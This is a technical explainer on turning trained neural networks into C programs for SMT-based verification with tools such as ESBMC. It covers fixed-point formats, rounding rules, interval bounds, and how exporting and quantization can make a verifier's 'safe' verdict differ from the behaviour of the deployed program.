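# Compiling a trained neural network into C code for software verification: fixed-point models and lookup tables for sigmoid and tanh

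## Background: networks, number formats and software verifiers

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, which a training procedure sets from examples. Engineers use these networks to classify images, recognise speech and steer machines, and in some of these jobs a wrong output can injure someone. Testing finds errors but seldom rules them out, because even a network with only two 32-bit inputs accepts about 1.8 × 10^19 input pairs. Formal verification aims to prove mathematically that no input within a stated range leads to a forbidden output.

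One way to get such a proof is to treat the trained network as software. In *Verifying Quantized Neural Networks using SMT-Based Model Checking*, Sena, Song and colleagues (2021) write the network as a C program and check it with ESBMC, a general verifier for C code. They replace the program's arithmetic with C functions that imitate fixed-point hardware, to match small devices. They also replace sigmoid and tanh, two curved functions that many networks contain, with tables of precomputed values to keep the verifier's task manageable. Each replacement can change what the program computes, so a verdict that is correct for the rewritten program may be wrong for the code on the device.

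### Neurons and activation functions

The building block of a network is the neuron. It multiplies each of its m inputs by a weight, adds up the products, and adds a constant called the bias:

u = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₘxₘ + b

The neuron then applies a non-linear activation function to u, and the result is its output. Training sets the weights and biases; the designer picks the activation function, usually one of these:

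- ReLU(u) = max(0, u)
- sigmoid(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u))
- tanh(u) = 2 · sigmoid(2u) − 1

ReLU is made of two straight pieces, so a C program can express it with a single "if". Sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, and tanh is the same curve rescaled to run from −1 to 1. Both use the exponential function, which is difficult for a small processor to handle and even more difficult for a verifier.

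Neurons sit in layers, each layer reading the outputs of the one before. In a network that classifies, the last layer produces one score per class and the highest score decides the answer. Sena and colleagues use a much smaller network as their motivating example, with two inputs, two ReLU neurons without biases, and an output that adds the two:

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(2x₁ − 3x₂) + ReLU(x₁ + 4x₂)

For the input (0.749, 0.498) the neurons give 0.004 and 2.741, and the output is 2.745.

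### Why small devices use integers, and what rounding does

These formulas assume real numbers with unlimited digits, but a computer stores each number in a finite number of bits. Training software mostly uses floating point, which stores a number as significant digits and an exponent. The common single-precision format uses 1 bit for the sign, 8 for the exponent and 23 for the digits.

Floating-point arithmetic uses a lot of energy and memory for a microcontroller, the small single-chip computer inside a sensor or a medical device. Such chips often have a few hundred kilobytes of memory and a power budget of milliwatts, according to *Quantized Neural Networks for Microcontrollers* (Abushahla, Varam and colleagues, 2025). Fast floating-point arithmetic typically needs a dedicated circuit that takes up silicon area and power. The paper estimates that replacing 32-bit floating point with 8-bit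 integers cuts the energy for one multiply-and-add step about twentyfold and memory use fourfold.

Designers therefore convert the network to integers, which is called quantization. An integer format represents a real number as an integer times a scale, sometimes with an offset. *16-bit Precision of Convolutional Neural Networks on Microcontroller Units for 8-bit Costs* (2026) gives an example for the range from −1 to 3, with a scale of 4/256 = 0.015625 and an offset of −64. The number −1 becomes −128, the lowest signed 8-bit integer. The number 3 would become 128, one more than the highest, so the conversion clamps it to 127. The fixed-point formats that Sena and colleagues use have no offset, and their scale is a power of two. With l bits for the fraction, neighbouring numbers are 2^(−l) apart, a gap called the quantization step.

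In floating point, unlike in fixed point, the gap between neighbouring numbers grows with their size, so a small term can be lost when it is added to a large one. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the example 2^24 + 1 − 2^24, which comes to 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision. The order of the terms can also change the result. In double precision with rounding downwards, 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 gives 0, while 2^53 − 2^53 + 1 gives 1. A neuron computes a long sum, and software libraries reorder such sums for speed, so the same weights can produce slightly different outputs on different machines.

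Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) note in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* that integers remove some of this trouble. Fixed-point addition is exact in any order if every intermediate result fits into the format. Errors come from converting the inputs and weights to fixed point and from multiplying them, because the products generally need more fraction bits than the format has. If a device rounds every product down to a multiple of 1/64, each product loses less than 1/64, but the sum for a neuron with 25 inputs can lose almost 25/64, or about 0.39, before it reaches the activation function.

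Even the two-neuron network shows the effect. Sena and colleagues require its output to be at least 2.7 and evaluate it with six fraction bits, a quantization step of 1/64. Its weights are whole numbers, so only the conversion of the two inputs loses anything, and a reader can check the arithmetic by hand:

| Arithmetic | x₁ | x₂ | Output | At least 2.7? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact real numbers | 0.749 | 0.498 | 2.745 | yes |
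| Step 1/64, inputs rounded down | 47/64 | 31/64 | 172/64 = 2.6875 | no |
| Step 1/64, inputs rounded to nearest | 48/64 | 32/64 | 176/64 = 2.75 | yes |

Sena and colleagues print 2.6867 for the quantized output. This is not a multiple of 1/64, but it is close enough to 2.6875 to suggest that they rounded down. Their point stands, but whether this network meets its requirement depends on the direction of rounding as well as the number of bits.

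### Safety properties

The requirement "at least 2.7" is a simple safety property. In general a safety property has the form

x ∈ H ⇒ f(x) ∈ G

This means that if the input lies in the region H, the output lies in the region G. In the two-neuron example, H contains a single point and G is the set of numbers from 2.7 upwards. Realistic properties cover regions with too many points to test one by one. Cordeiro and colleagues describe such a property from ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark in which a network uses five measurements of another aircraft's position and motion to choose one of five advisories. The property is that the network must not advise "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching.

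Researchers most often study robustness around one input c, for instance one particular photograph. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, state it as

‖x − c‖ ≤ ε ⇒ arg max f(x) = arg max f(c)

where arg max picks the class with the highest score. Every input within distance ε of c must receive the same class as c. If distance means the largest change in any single component, H is a box, and a program can describe it with a lower and an upper limit for each input. Robustness is a modest property. It does not require the class at c to be the correct one, and it covers no input outside the box.

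### SMT solvers and bounded model checkers

An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver searches for values of the variables that make a logical formula true. De Moura and Bjørner illustrate this in *Satisfiability Modulo Theories* with the formula "a < 3, and either a ≥ 3 or a ≥ 5". The solver first treats a ≥ 3 and a ≥ 5 as true-or-false variables and finds a candidate in which the first is false and the second is true. A component that handles arithmetic rejects this candidate because no number is both below 3 and at least 5. The solver then adds the missing rule that a ≥ 5 implies a ≥ 3, searches again, and finds no remaining candidates, so the formula is unsatisfiable.

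Besides ordinary arithmetic, solvers commonly handle arrays and bit vectors, which are fixed-width numbers as a processor stores them. Modelling a program's integers as bit vectors instead of mathematical integers can reverse the solver's answer. De Moura and Bjørner give the example of a search routine that adds two array positions, both equal to 2^30. The mathematical sum is 2^31, but a signed 32-bit integer cannot hold that value, so the processor treats the result as −2^31, which is not a valid array position. A proof over mathematical integers would miss this error.

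A bounded model checker translates a program into a formula for such a solver. The following three lines of C are a network of one neuron, with weight 2, bias −3 and ReLU:

```c
int x = nondet_int(); assume(x >= 0 && x <= 10);
int y = 2*x - 3; if (y < 0) y = 0;
assert(y <= 16);
```

`nondet_int` returns an arbitrary integer, `assume` discards every execution in which x is outside the range 0 to 10, and `assert` states the property. The checker combines the assumption, the two assignments to y and the negation of the assertion into one formula. Any solution is an input that breaks the property, and here the solver finds x = 10, which gives y = 17. If the 16 in the last line is changed to 17, the formula has no solution and the checker reports "safe".

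The checker is "bounded" because it unrolls each loop a fixed number of times. Baier, Beyer and colleagues (2024) explain in *Software Verification with CPAchecker 3.0* that a checker that finds no counterexample may declare the program correct only if it has unrolled every loop completely. Otherwise, the answer is "unknown". The loops of an ordinary feedforward network can in principle be unrolled completely, because the numbers of layers and weights are known in advance, but the resulting formula is very large.

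A "safe" verdict also covers only the conditions that the checker examined. In *The C Bounded Model Checker*, Kroening, Schrammel and Tautschnig (2023) run their tool CBMC on a short absolute-value function, and it reports success because the source contains no assertions. With overflow checks on, CBMC finds that the function fails for −2147483648, whose positive counterpart does not fit in a signed 32-bit integer. They also warn that an `assume` that no input can satisfy makes every later assertion pass.

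ESBMC grew out of the same code base as CBMC but relies on SMT solvers throughout (Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior, 2026, *ESBMC*). Lucas Cordeiro, who leads its development, also co-authored the work by Sena and colleagues and by Manino and colleagues, so much of the evidence on this method comes from people close to the tool.

### Three objects and two kinds of wrong verdict

A neural network that an engineer verifies and deploys exists in three forms. The real-valued network is the function defined by its formulas, computed with exact real numbers. The deployed program is the code that runs on the device, with its own number format, rounding and library functions. The verified model is the C program that the verifier analyses, interpreted under the verifier's assumptions about the machine and its libraries. A proof about one form does not necessarily hold for another.

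Manino and colleagues show how the real-valued network and a program can differ in a single activation function, SoftSign, defined as x / (|x| + 1). Over the real numbers, SoftSign never decreases as x grows. In single precision, SoftSign of 15 is 0.9375, but for an input about 0.000003 larger the result drops to roughly 0.93749994. This happens because neighbouring single-precision numbers lie twice as far apart above 16 as below it, so the sum in the denominator rounds up by enough to outweigh the larger numerator. Such differences can invalidate proofs about whole networks. Jia and Rinard, in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020), constructed inputs that show two verifiers of real-valued networks are wrong about the floating-point computation.

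Analysing C code instead of formulas narrows this gap but does not close it. The verifier CPAchecker assumes a 32-bit x86 processor running Linux unless the user selects the 64-bit version, and a microcontroller may be neither. If the source code of a library function is missing, CPAchecker allows for behaviours the function does not have, which Baier and colleagues give as a cause of false alarms. The C mathematical library is a particular problem because the exact results of functions such as tanh vary between implementations. George, Cruden and colleagues (2026) note in *TorchLean* that the computation can also change silently before any C code exists, when the network is exported from the training software or its inputs are prepared. If the padding around the images is wrong, for example, the proof may be valid but it applies to a different network.

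Szász and colleagues call a verifier sound if every property it declares true is true, and complete if it declares every true property true. These definitions do not specify which object the property is true of, so Szász and colleagues distinguish theoretical soundness, which concerns the real-valued network, from practical soundness, which concerns the deployed program. They prove that theoretical soundness does not imply practical soundness. Sena and colleagues at one point use "sound" in nearly the opposite sense, for a method whose "unsafe" verdicts are reliable.

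A verifier's verdict can be wrong about the deployed program in two ways. In a false safe verdict, the verifier reports "safe" although the deployed program can violate the property. A spurious counterexample is an input that the verifier reports as violating the property but that causes no violation when the deployed program runs on it.

Both errors can occur with the two-neuron network. If the device rounds its inputs down, it outputs 2.6875 and violates the requirement. A verifier that works with real numbers computes 2.745, and one that uses a C model rounding to nearest computes 2.75, so both wrongly report "safe". If the device rounds to nearest but the C model rounds down, the verifier reports a violation at (0.749, 0.498), although the device outputs 2.75 and meets the requirement. In each case, the verifier's result is correct for the program it analyzes, but that program differs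 from the one on the device.

A false alarm is easier to catch than a false safe verdict, because an engineer can run the reported counterexample on the device and see whether the violation occurs. CPAchecker generates a small test program for this purpose, though running it on a desktop computer shows only whether the violation occurs on that computer. A false safe verdict comes with no input to try, so the only protection is an argument, made beforehand, that the verified model covers everything the deployed program can do. Szász and colleagues see fixed-point arithmetic as an interesting alternative to floating point here, because its rounding error can have a known bound.

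## From a trained network to an annotated C program

Training software saves a network as a file of layers and weights, which is data rather than a program. Before a software verifier can analyse the network, an engineer has to turn this file into C, state which inputs the program may receive and state which outputs count as errors. In *QNNVerifier*, Song, Manino and colleagues (2021) present an open-source tool that covers the whole procedure in five steps:

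1. The tool converts a Keras, TensorFlow, ONNX or NNet file into C.
2. The user adds `assume` statements for the inputs and `assert` statements for the outputs.
3. Frama-C, an analyser for C code, computes a lower and an upper bound for each neuron, and QNNVerifier writes these bounds into the program as further `assume` statements.
4. QNNVerifier replaces the arithmetic that the user has selected with fixed-point functions, in one number format for the whole network, and the activation functions with lookup tables.
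5. ESBMC searches the resulting program for a counterexample.

If ESBMC finds no counterexample, Song and colleagues consider the network safe and "ready to be deployed". That conclusion holds only if the verified model still covers the deployed program. Exporting the network, adding bounds and replacing operations can each make the model miss some of that program's behaviors.

The method began in 2019, when Sena and coauthors used ESBMC on networks written in CUDA, Nvidia's programming language for its graphics chips. Sena, Alves and colleagues (2020) added fixed-point arithmetic in *Incremental Verification of Fixed-Point Implementations of Neural Networks*. They used the official documentation to write substitutes for two Nvidia libraries, one for matrix arithmetic and one for neural network operations, and compared the outputs with those of the originals on test data. Their tool read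 the network from an NNet file, a format for fully connected networks, and rebuilt the computation from the substitutes. They describe the result as verification of actual CUDA implementations, which somewhat overstates it because ESBMC did not check Nvidia's own library code.

In their 2021 work, Sena and colleagues drop CUDA and treat single-threaded C as an abstraction of all the systems on which a network might run. The value of a proof then depends on how the C code relates to the implementation on the device. If an engineer compiles the exported C for the device, the deployed program and the verified model both come from that code, and the engineer only needs to account for what the verification steps changed. If the device uses something else, such as CUDA or a custom circuit, someone has to show separately that it computes the same thing as the C program.

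Manino and colleagues count ESBMC among eight actively maintained verifiers that can handle C programs with floating-point numbers. Their collection of 912 neural network programs has been part of the official tasks of SV-COMP, the annual software verification competition, since the 2026 edition.

### Exporting a network and stating the property

A common exporter for Keras, the network library inside TensorFlow, is PlasmaControl's *keras2c*, which produces C code that needs only the standard libraries. Version 2.0 appeared in December 2025. Conlin, Erickson and colleagues (2021) explain in *Keras2c* that the tool, like Keras, treats each layer as a function, so a network becomes a series of function calls. For networks in ONNX, a format for exchanging them between training programs, onnx2c generates the C code. According to ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, onnx2c targets microcontrollers,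 allocates its buffers at compile time and needs only C's standard math library. Fixed buffers also help a verifier, because it doesn't have to reason about dynamic memory.

The two-neuron network from the background section, f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(2x₁ − 3x₂) + ReLU(x₁ + 4x₂), looks roughly like this after export, with the inputs and the property added. Because C counts from 0, x₁ and x₂ become `x[0]` and `x[1]`:

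```c
extern float __VERIFIER_nondet_float(void);
extern void __VERIFIER_assume(_Bool condition);
void reach_error(void) { }

static const float W[2][2] = {{2.0f, -3.0f}, {1.0f, 4.0f}};
static const float B[2] = {0.0f, 0.0f};

float network(const float x[2]) {
  float out = 0.0f;
  for (int k = 0; k < 2; ++k) {            /* one neuron per pass */
    float u = B[k];
    for (int j = 0; j < 2; ++j)
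      u += W[k][j] * x[j];
    out += (u < 0.0f) ? 0.0f : u;          /* ReLU, then the sum */
  }
  return out;
}

int main(void) {
  float x[2];
  x[0] = __VERIFIER_nondet_float();
  x[1] = __VERIFIER_nondet_float();
  __VERIFIER_assume(x[0] >= 0.70f && x[0] <= 0.80f);
  __VERIFIER_assume(x[1] >= 0.45f && x[1] <= 0.50f);
  float y = network(x);
  if (!(y >= 2.52f)) reach_error();
  return 0;
}
```

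The weights and biases are constant arrays, and the layer is a pair of nested loops. An exporter can also write straight-line code, with one statement per neuron and the weights as literal numbers, such as `a = 2.0f*x[0] - 3.0f*x[1]`. Sena and colleagues write that feedforward network code contains no loops, which is true only of the straight-line form. The difference has little effect on bounded model checking, because the checker can unroll such loops completely.

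The `main` function contains the safety property, which requires an output of at least 2.52 for every input in a given box. For a classifier, the assertion would compare scores, as in `assert(y2 > y1)` if class 2 is correct. Many classifiers end in a softmax layer, which uses the exponential function to turn the scores into probabilities. Sena and colleagues leave this layer out of the C code because it does not change which class has the highest score.

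The listing follows the conventions of SV-COMP, which replace `assert` with a call to a function named `reach_error`. The verifier has to decide whether any execution starting from `main` can reach that call. The condition `!(y >= 2.52f)` is safer than `y < 2.52f` because it also catches NaN ("not a number"), the floating-point value that results from operations such as 0/0. Every ordering comparison with NaN is false, so with `y < 2.52f` a network that returned NaN would pass the test.

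SV-COMP also requires that the program be a single source file, contain no undefined behaviour and make any assumptions about the host machine explicit. To meet these rules, Manino and colleagues merge the property, the exported network and its support code into one file, run it through GCC's preprocessor, remove GCC-specific markings, and compile the result as a final check. A separate file records the word size (32 or 64 bits) and the expected verdict. The C file may still include standard headers such as `math.h`, so if it calls `tanhf`, the verifier must supply its own model of that function.

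Sena and colleagues ran their experiments with ESBMC's checks for division by zero, invalid pointers and out-of-bounds array accesses switched off. These checks take time and do not directly concern the network's outputs. But without them, a "safe" verdict does not rule out that the program reads past the end of an array such as a lookup table.

### What the exporter decides

The same network file can produce different C programs, because the exporter has to set the order of the arithmetic operations, the number types and the library functions. Manino and colleagues point out that an ONNX file does not necessarily fix that order.

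Manino and colleagues saw the consequences when they used onnx2c to translate networks from a competition for real-valued verifiers into C. The earlier verifiers had found counterexamples to 208 properties. When the researchers ran these inputs through the C programs, none of the known counterexamples to two of the properties still caused a violation. The share is small, but the test could not detect changes in properties that the earlier verifiers had declared safe, because there were no counterexamples to run.

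The choice of number types is less visible. In February 2026 the company emmtrix announced an exporter called emx-onnx-cgen in *New Open-Source Release*. By default the exporter adds single-precision values in double precision, but it has an option to stay in single precision. The default is usually more accurate, but it can give different results. For example, the sum 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 is 1 in the exported program and 0 in single precision. A verifier that analyses a single-precision version of the network is therefore analysing a different function from the one the exported program computes.

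An exporter may leave the weights out of the C file. If the weights total more than 102,400 bytes (25,600 single-precision numbers), emx-onnx-cgen by default puts large weights into a binary file that the program loads at startup. keras2c has an option to do the same with text files. A verifier that reads only the C source then does not have the values of those weights, so for verification the user has to keep them in the source as constants.

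Exporting a convolutional layer, which slides a small grid of weights across an image, also requires choosing an algorithm. *ACETONE*, a code generator from the French aerospace research centre ONERA, lets the user choose between six nested loops and several forms of matrix multiplication. All of them give the same result in real arithmetic, but floating-point rounding can make their results differ.

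De Albuquerque Silva, Carle and colleagues (2022) designed *ACETONE* as part of an effort to make network code acceptable to aviation authorities. Engineers can trace its C code back to the network description and calculate the code's worst-case execution time. Aviation bodies are drafting a standard for machine learning, ED 324/ARP 6983. *Formal description of ML models for unambiguous implementation* (2023) gives the main objective of the standard's implementation part as "semantics preservation", meaning that the program on the aircraft should behave as the trained model did. A working group called SONNX is developing a version of ONNX for safety-critical systems, and its members include Airbus, Thales and ONERA, according to Critical Software, which also takes part.

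Generated C code can preserve a network's semantics without reproducing the training software's outputs exactly. In *Extension of ACETONE C code generator for multi-core architectures*, Aït-Aïssa, Carle and colleagues (2026) say that ACETONE's code preserves semantics because it carries out the operations in the network description and produces outputs very close to those of the training software. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (2025) notes that the term can mean matching numbers or only matching classes. Exporters generally check closeness by running examples. For instance, emx-onnx-cgen has a command that compares the C program's outputs with those of a standard ONNX program and by default accepts values up to 100 floating-point steps apart, where one step is the gap between neighbouring floating-point numbers.

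For an output near 2.5 in single precision, 100 steps come to about 0.000024. The two-neuron network's smallest output in the input box is 2.55, a margin of 0.03 over the required 2.52, so a discrepancy of 0.000024 would not matter. When the margin is smaller, a property can hold in one program and fail in another that passes the comparison. The comparison also covers only the inputs tested.

The 2026 extension of ACETONE distributes the layers over several processor cores. It leaves the sequential code of each layer unchanged but adds synchronization between the cores, which complicates C-level proofs. Sena and colleagues restrict their method to single-threaded code. A proof using their method could cover the arithmetic in the layers, but it would not show that one core waits for another's results.

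### When the order of additions matters

The arithmetic determines whether the order in which an exporter adds terms can change a verdict. A signed 8-bit integer holds values from −128 to 127. If a neuron adds 100, 100 and −100 in that order with wrap-around, 100 + 100 becomes 200 − 256 = −56, and subtracting 100 gives −156, which wraps to −156 + 256 = 100. The order 100 − 100 + 100 also gives 100, without overflow.

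Wrap-around addition of n-bit numbers is addition modulo 2^n. Each overflow shifts the running total by a multiple of 2^n, which does not affect the final n bits. Adding the same terms in any order therefore gives the same result, even if only some orders overflow along the way. The result is still wrong if the true sum does not fit into the format.

With saturating arithmetic, the result of a sum can depend on the order of its terms. If the maximum value is 127, then 100 + 100 saturates to 127, and subtracting 100 leaves 27. Computing 100 − 100 + 100 from left to right gives 100 instead. Floating-point results can also depend on the order.

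In wrap-around arithmetic, additions can be reordered without changing the result, but moving a rounding step can change it. Suppose two products are each worth three quarters of a quantization step, and the device rounds down. If it rounds each product before adding, the sum is 0. If it adds the products in a wider register and rounds once at the end, the sum is 1.5 steps, which rounds down to 1. Many devices have such registers, so a verifier's fixed-point functions must round at the same points as the device does.

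Sena and colleagues tested whether the order of additions affects verification, using two small fixed-point networks. One version of the code adds the products one after another in a loop. The other adds them in pairs, then adds the resulting sums in pairs, until one sum remains. They verified 156 cases with each version. The verdicts agreed in 155, and in the remaining case the loop version produced a counterexample while the paired version ran out of resources. They conclude that their method is insensitive to the order of operations. Wrap-around addition is guaranteed to give the same result in any order, but the experiment also showed that verification time hardly changes. The conclusion does not carry over to floating point, where changing the order of additions can change the result.

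### From C code to a smaller formula

ESBMC first rewrites the program so that it assigns each variable only once, a form called static single assignment. Whenever the original code changes a variable, the new form introduces a fresh name. With the loops unrolled and some trivial steps left out, the two-neuron network becomes:

```
a1 = 2*x0 - 3*x1
a2 = (a1 < 0 ? 0 : a1)
b1 = x0 + 4*x1
b2 = (b1 < 0 ? 0 : b1)
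y1 = a2 + b2
```

Each line can now serve as an equation in the SMT solver's formula. These equations have no solution when combined with the limits on `x0` and `x1` and the negated property, y1 < 2.52, because the output never falls below 2.55 and the rounding errors are far too small to bring it below 2.52. Realistic networks produce much longer formulas. For example, a character-recognition network from Sena and colleagues, with 25 inputs and layers of 10, 4 and 5 neurons, contains 310 multiplications by weights.

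Several techniques shorten the formula before the solver starts. Expression simplification applies rules that hold for any input. "A and true" becomes A, a choice whose condition is always false becomes its second branch, and a choice between two identical values becomes that value. These rules are simple, but without them Sena and colleagues could not check any property within 128 gigabytes of memory.

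Slicing removes whatever cannot influence the property. Sena and colleagues illustrate it with a network of three ReLU neurons. Its inputs x and y are each 0 or 1, and its neurons compute

- a = ReLU(2x − 3y)
- b = ReLU(x + 4y)
- f = ReLU(3x + y)

The program asserts that a ≤ 2, b ≤ 5 and f ≤ 4. If the user checks only f ≤ 4, ESBMC starts from that assertion, collects the variables on which it depends, and deletes the rest. This removes a and b, leaving the two inputs, the equations for f and the assertion. In a complete network, ESBMC can usually delete less because most neurons contribute to the output.

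Balancing rearranges long sums. If a neuron has eight products, adding them from left to right makes a chain of seven additions, each of which needs the result of the one before. Adding them in pairs still takes seven additions, but the longest chain has only three. Sena and colleagues describe the balanced formulas as smaller, although in this example balancing reduces the depth, not the number of operations. They also call the rearranged formulas semantically equivalent, which is correct for wrap-around arithmetic. Rebalancing a saturating or floating-point sum can change its result, so the verifier would be analysing a different program from the original.

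### Interval bounds as extra assumptions

Every ReLU is a branch. With n undecided branches, a solver may have to check up to 2^n combinations, so each branch the verifier can settle beforehand may halve the search.

In the three-neuron example, known ranges decide two of the three ReLU branches. Since x and y are 0 or 1, the sum for a (2x − 3y) lies between −3 and 2, the sum for b (x + 4y) between 0 and 5, and the sum for f (3x + y) between 0 and 4. The sums for b and f are never negative, so their ReLUs never change them and ESBMC can delete those ReLUs. Only the ReLU for a remains undecided. The ranges also prove all three assertions, because a cannot exceed 2 after its ReLU, b cannot exceed 5, and f cannot exceed 4.

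Sena and colleagues present this example as a case for incremental solving, in which ESBMC checks each branch condition with the solver while it is still building the formula. In their experiments, the many extra solver calls gave no benefit, so they switched the feature off. Interval analysis obtains the same kind of information with less computation by tracking lower and upper bounds through the program without a solver.

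For a weighted sum, the rule is simple. If input xᵢ lies between lᵢ and hᵢ, the smallest possible value of the sum takes lᵢ where the weight is positive and hᵢ where it is negative:

lower bound = b + Σ(wᵢ > 0) wᵢlᵢ + Σ(wᵢ < 0) wᵢhᵢ

The upper bound swaps lᵢ and hᵢ. ReLU then replaces any negative bound with 0. With the input box from the listing, in which x₁ runs from 0.70 to 0.80 and x₂ from 0.45 to 0.50, the two-neuron network gives:

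| Quantity | Interval analysis | Exact range |
|---|---|---|
| 2x₁ − 3x₂ | −0.10 to 0.25 | −0.10 to 0.25 |
| x₁ + 4x₂ | 2.50 to 2.80 | 2.50 to 2.80 |
| Output after both ReLUs | 2.50 to 3.05 | 2.55 to 2.90 |

The bounds for each neuron are exact, but the bounds for the output are too wide because interval analysis does not account for both neurons using the same x₂. The first neuron reaches its minimum when x₂ is large and the second when x₂ is small, so they cannot reach their minimums together. The resulting lower bound of 2.50 is too low to prove the requirement of 2.52, so the solver still has to check it. This check is simpler because the second neuron's ReLU never changes its input and can be removed.

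The bounds reach the verifier as ordinary C. In a straight-line version of the program, where `b` holds the second neuron's weighted sum, the tool would insert a line such as

```c
__VERIFIER_assume(b >= 2.49f && b <= 2.81f);
```

The constants here lie just outside the computed interval to leave room for rounding. If a printed bound is even slightly too tight, the `assume` statement discards executions that can happen, along with any error in them.

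The 2020 study used an interval generator inside ESBMC. The generator starts with no limits on any variable, follows the program from `main`, narrows the intervals as it goes and merges them where branches meet. The study's pseudocode for a table-based sigmoid contains a dangerous error. In the branch for table positions of 4000 and above, it assumes a position of at least 4001, which excludes 4000. In 2021, Sena and colleagues kept ESBMC's interval analysis, which handled only integers, and added Frama-C, which also computes intervals for floating-point variables.

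The two 2021 papers compute the intervals at different stages. Sena and colleagues describe replacing the arithmetic with fixed-point functions first and computing the intervals afterwards. Song and colleagues run Frama-C before the replacement, so its bounds describe the floating-point program. Fixed-point rounding can push a neuron's value outside such a bound, and ESBMC would then leave out the execution in which the two kinds of arithmetic give different results.

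## Fixed-point arithmetic written as C functions

In its fourth step, QNNVerifier replaces arithmetic operators with calls to C functions that compute with integers. In the code for a neuron, `*` becomes `fxp_mult` and `+` becomes `fxp_add`. These functions are only a few lines long, but they determine how the program rounds and handles overflow. A device may do either differently.

### The format ⟨k,l⟩

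Sena and colleagues write a fixed-point format as ⟨k,l⟩, with k bits for the sign and the integer part and l bits for the fraction. The program stores a number X as the integer X · 2^l in k + l bits. In ⟨5,3⟩, for example, 3.25 becomes 26, which is 00011010 in binary. The first five bits represent 3 and the last three represent 2/8.

Negative numbers use two's complement, in which the top bit counts negatively. Abreu, Cordeiro and Filho (2013), in *Verifying Fixed-Point Digital Filters using SMT-Based Bounded Model Checking*, give the value of a bit pattern as

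X = −b₍k−1₎ · 2^(k−1) + b₍k−2₎ · 2^(k−2) + … + b₍−l₎ · 2^(−l)

The smallest number has only the top bit set, and the largest has every bit set except the top one. The range is therefore

−2^(k−1) ≤ X ≤ 2^(k−1) − 2^(−l)

and the quantization step is 2^(−l). The format ⟨2,4⟩ runs from −2 to 1.9375 in steps of 0.0625.

Sena and colleagues misstate the maximum value of ⟨2,2⟩. They warn against using this format for values between −15.5 and 15.5 because values above 3.75 would not fit, but its maximum is 1.75 under their own definition, which includes a sign bit. The maximum would be 3.75 only if all four bits were read as an unsigned number. The format they recommend instead, ⟨5,2⟩, does suit the data, since it runs from −16 to 15.75.

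Sources also differ in how they count the sign bit. A University of Manchester master's dissertation (2023), which builds on the work by Sena and colleagues and has the same title, counts it separately from the integer bits. The dissertation's 8-bit format with four integer bits and three fraction bits runs from −16 to 15.875, so Sena and colleagues would write it as ⟨5,3⟩. Using 4 as k in their notation would halve the intended range.

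### The operations as integer code

The two-neuron example from the background section uses four integer bits and six fraction bits. A minimal set of functions for that format looks like this:

```c
#include <stdint.h>
#define L    6                      /* fraction bits         */
#define ONE  (1 << L)               /* 64 represents 1.0     */
#define TOP  511                    /* represents 7.984375   */
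#define LOW  (-512)                 /* represents -8         */
typedef int32_t fxp_t;

fxp_t fit(int64_t v);               /* the overflow rule     */

fxp_t fxp_float_to_fxp(float x)  { return fit((int64_t)(x * ONE)); }
fxp_t fxp_add(fxp_t a, fxp_t b)  { return fit((int64_t)a + b); }
fxp_t fxp_mult(fxp_t a, fxp_t b) { return fit(((int64_t)a * b) >> L); }
fxp_t fxp_div(fxp_t a, fxp_t b)  { return fit(((int64_t)a * ONE) / b); }
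```

Conversion multiplies a value by 64 and drops the fractional part, so 0.749 becomes 47.936 and then 47. The neuron function that Sena and colleagues print takes its weights and inputs as `float` values and converts them one by one. A device would normally store weights already converted to integers, which gives the same results as long as both conversions round the same way.

Sena and colleagues also ran ESBMC with the `-fixedbv` option. According to the CPROVER manual, CBMC's option of the same name turns every `float` and `double` into a fixed-point number. If ESBMC's option does the same, the values lose some digits before they reach the conversion function.

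Addition is the easy case. Both integers count 64ths, so their sum does too, and the function only has to check that it fits.

The product of a/64 and b/64 is ab/4096, so the integer ab has twelve fraction bits, and shifting it right by six places restores the format. The product of two n-bit numbers can need 2n bits, so the function multiplies in a 64-bit type before it shifts. For 47/64 times 31/64, the integer product is 1457, and 1457/64 is about 22.77. The shift keeps 22, which represents 0.34375, while the exact product is about 0.3557.

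Dividing a by b cancels their scales and would leave the quotient with no fraction bits, so the function first multiplies the numerator by 64. One divided by three becomes 64 · 64 / 192 = 21.33, and C's integer division keeps 21, or 0.328125. The quotient can fall outside the format's range even when both operands are small. For example, 1 divided by 1/64 is 64, eight times the format's upper limit. The function also needs to check that b is not zero, which matters because Sena and colleagues ran ESBMC with its own division check off. Many networks don't need division, since a neuron only multiplies and adds, but SoftSign does, as does a layer that normalises by a computed value.

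ESBMC translates the fixed-point C code into bit-vector operations, so the solver needs no special theory of fixed-point numbers. Other researchers have built such a theory.

### Five ways to round

The listing above rounds in two different ways. A cast from `float` to an integer type rounds towards zero, so −47.936 becomes −47. A right shift of a negative number rounds down on most processors, so −22.77 becomes −23. The C standard leaves the result of that shift to the compiler, so the verifier and the device's compiler might produce different values.

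The Manchester dissertation rounds products more carefully. Its multiplication function checks the highest bit that the shift will discard and adds one to the result if that bit is set. It treats negative products as positive and restores the sign afterwards. This rounds to the nearest step, with ties away from zero. Its conversion, however, is a plain cast. The dissertation's text gives 1.25 for 1.231 with three fraction bits, which is correct for rounding to nearest, but the printed cast would give 1.125.

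Processors differ as well. Microchip's *Rounding*, a page of documentation for the company's 16-bit devices, lists three modes. "Truncation" rounds down, "conventional" rounding goes to the nearest step with ties upwards, and "convergent" rounding goes to the nearest step with ties to the even neighbour. Together with the cast and the dissertation's function, that makes five rules. The following table applies them to values measured in quantization steps:

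| Rule | 2.5 | −2.5 | −2.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Down (Microchip's truncation) | 2 | −3 | −3 |
| Towards zero (C cast) | 2 | −2 | −2 |
| Nearest, ties upwards (Microchip's conventional mode) | 3 | −2 | −3 |
| Nearest, ties away from zero (the dissertation's product) | 3 | −3 | −3 |
| Nearest, ties to even (Microchip's convergent mode) | 2 | −2 | −3 |

No two rows are the same. A programmer can select Microchip's mode with a compiler switch for the whole program or with an attribute for one function. If the switch sets the mode, the C source does not show which rule the device will follow, so a verifier that uses only the source must assume one.

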